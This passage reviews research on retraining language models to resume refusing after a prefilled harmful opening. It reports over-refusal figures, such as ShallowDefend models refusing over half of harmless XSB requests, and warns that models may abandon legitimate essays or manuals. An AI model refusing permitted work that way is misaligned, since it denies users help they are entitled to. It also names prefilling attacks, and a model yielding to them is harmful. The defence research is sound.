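Recovery training seems to reduce general ability only slightly. When Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred Llama's answers 51.8% of the time before retraining and 49.5% after. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. These benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so they would not show whether a model had started refusing reasonable requests.

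The evidence is mixed on whether retraining increases needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues' method increases them substantially, often to more than 10% of harmless requests. But in their figures for Gemma-2-9B, the retrained model refused 12.8% of harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the original. The effect may depend on the model and on how many harmless examples the training includes.

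ShallowDefend has a clearer drawback. The trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, up from 30.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but a user asking a legitimate question about a sensitive topic would notice it. Some of the competing defences refused harmless requests about as often. On Llama, the strongest of them gave safe answers 86.3% of the time and refused 50.3% of the harmless XSB requests. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed, but those tests bypassed the chat format and so never triggered the assessment and decision.

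Young points out that completing an answer and adding context may sometimes be better than refusing partway through. A model that has learned to stop whenever its text looks harmful might also abandon a history essay or a safety manual. XSTest would probably miss this because its questions are short. A better test would prefill long, legitimate answers on dangerous subjects and measure how often the retrained model abandons them.

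All of these retraining experiments used open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) as deeply aligned, but their description doesn't establish that Anthropic trained the model on recovery examples. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that the company tests for susceptibility to prefilling. Such a test can show whether a model goes back to refusing after a prefilled harmful opening, but not which part of its training caused this.
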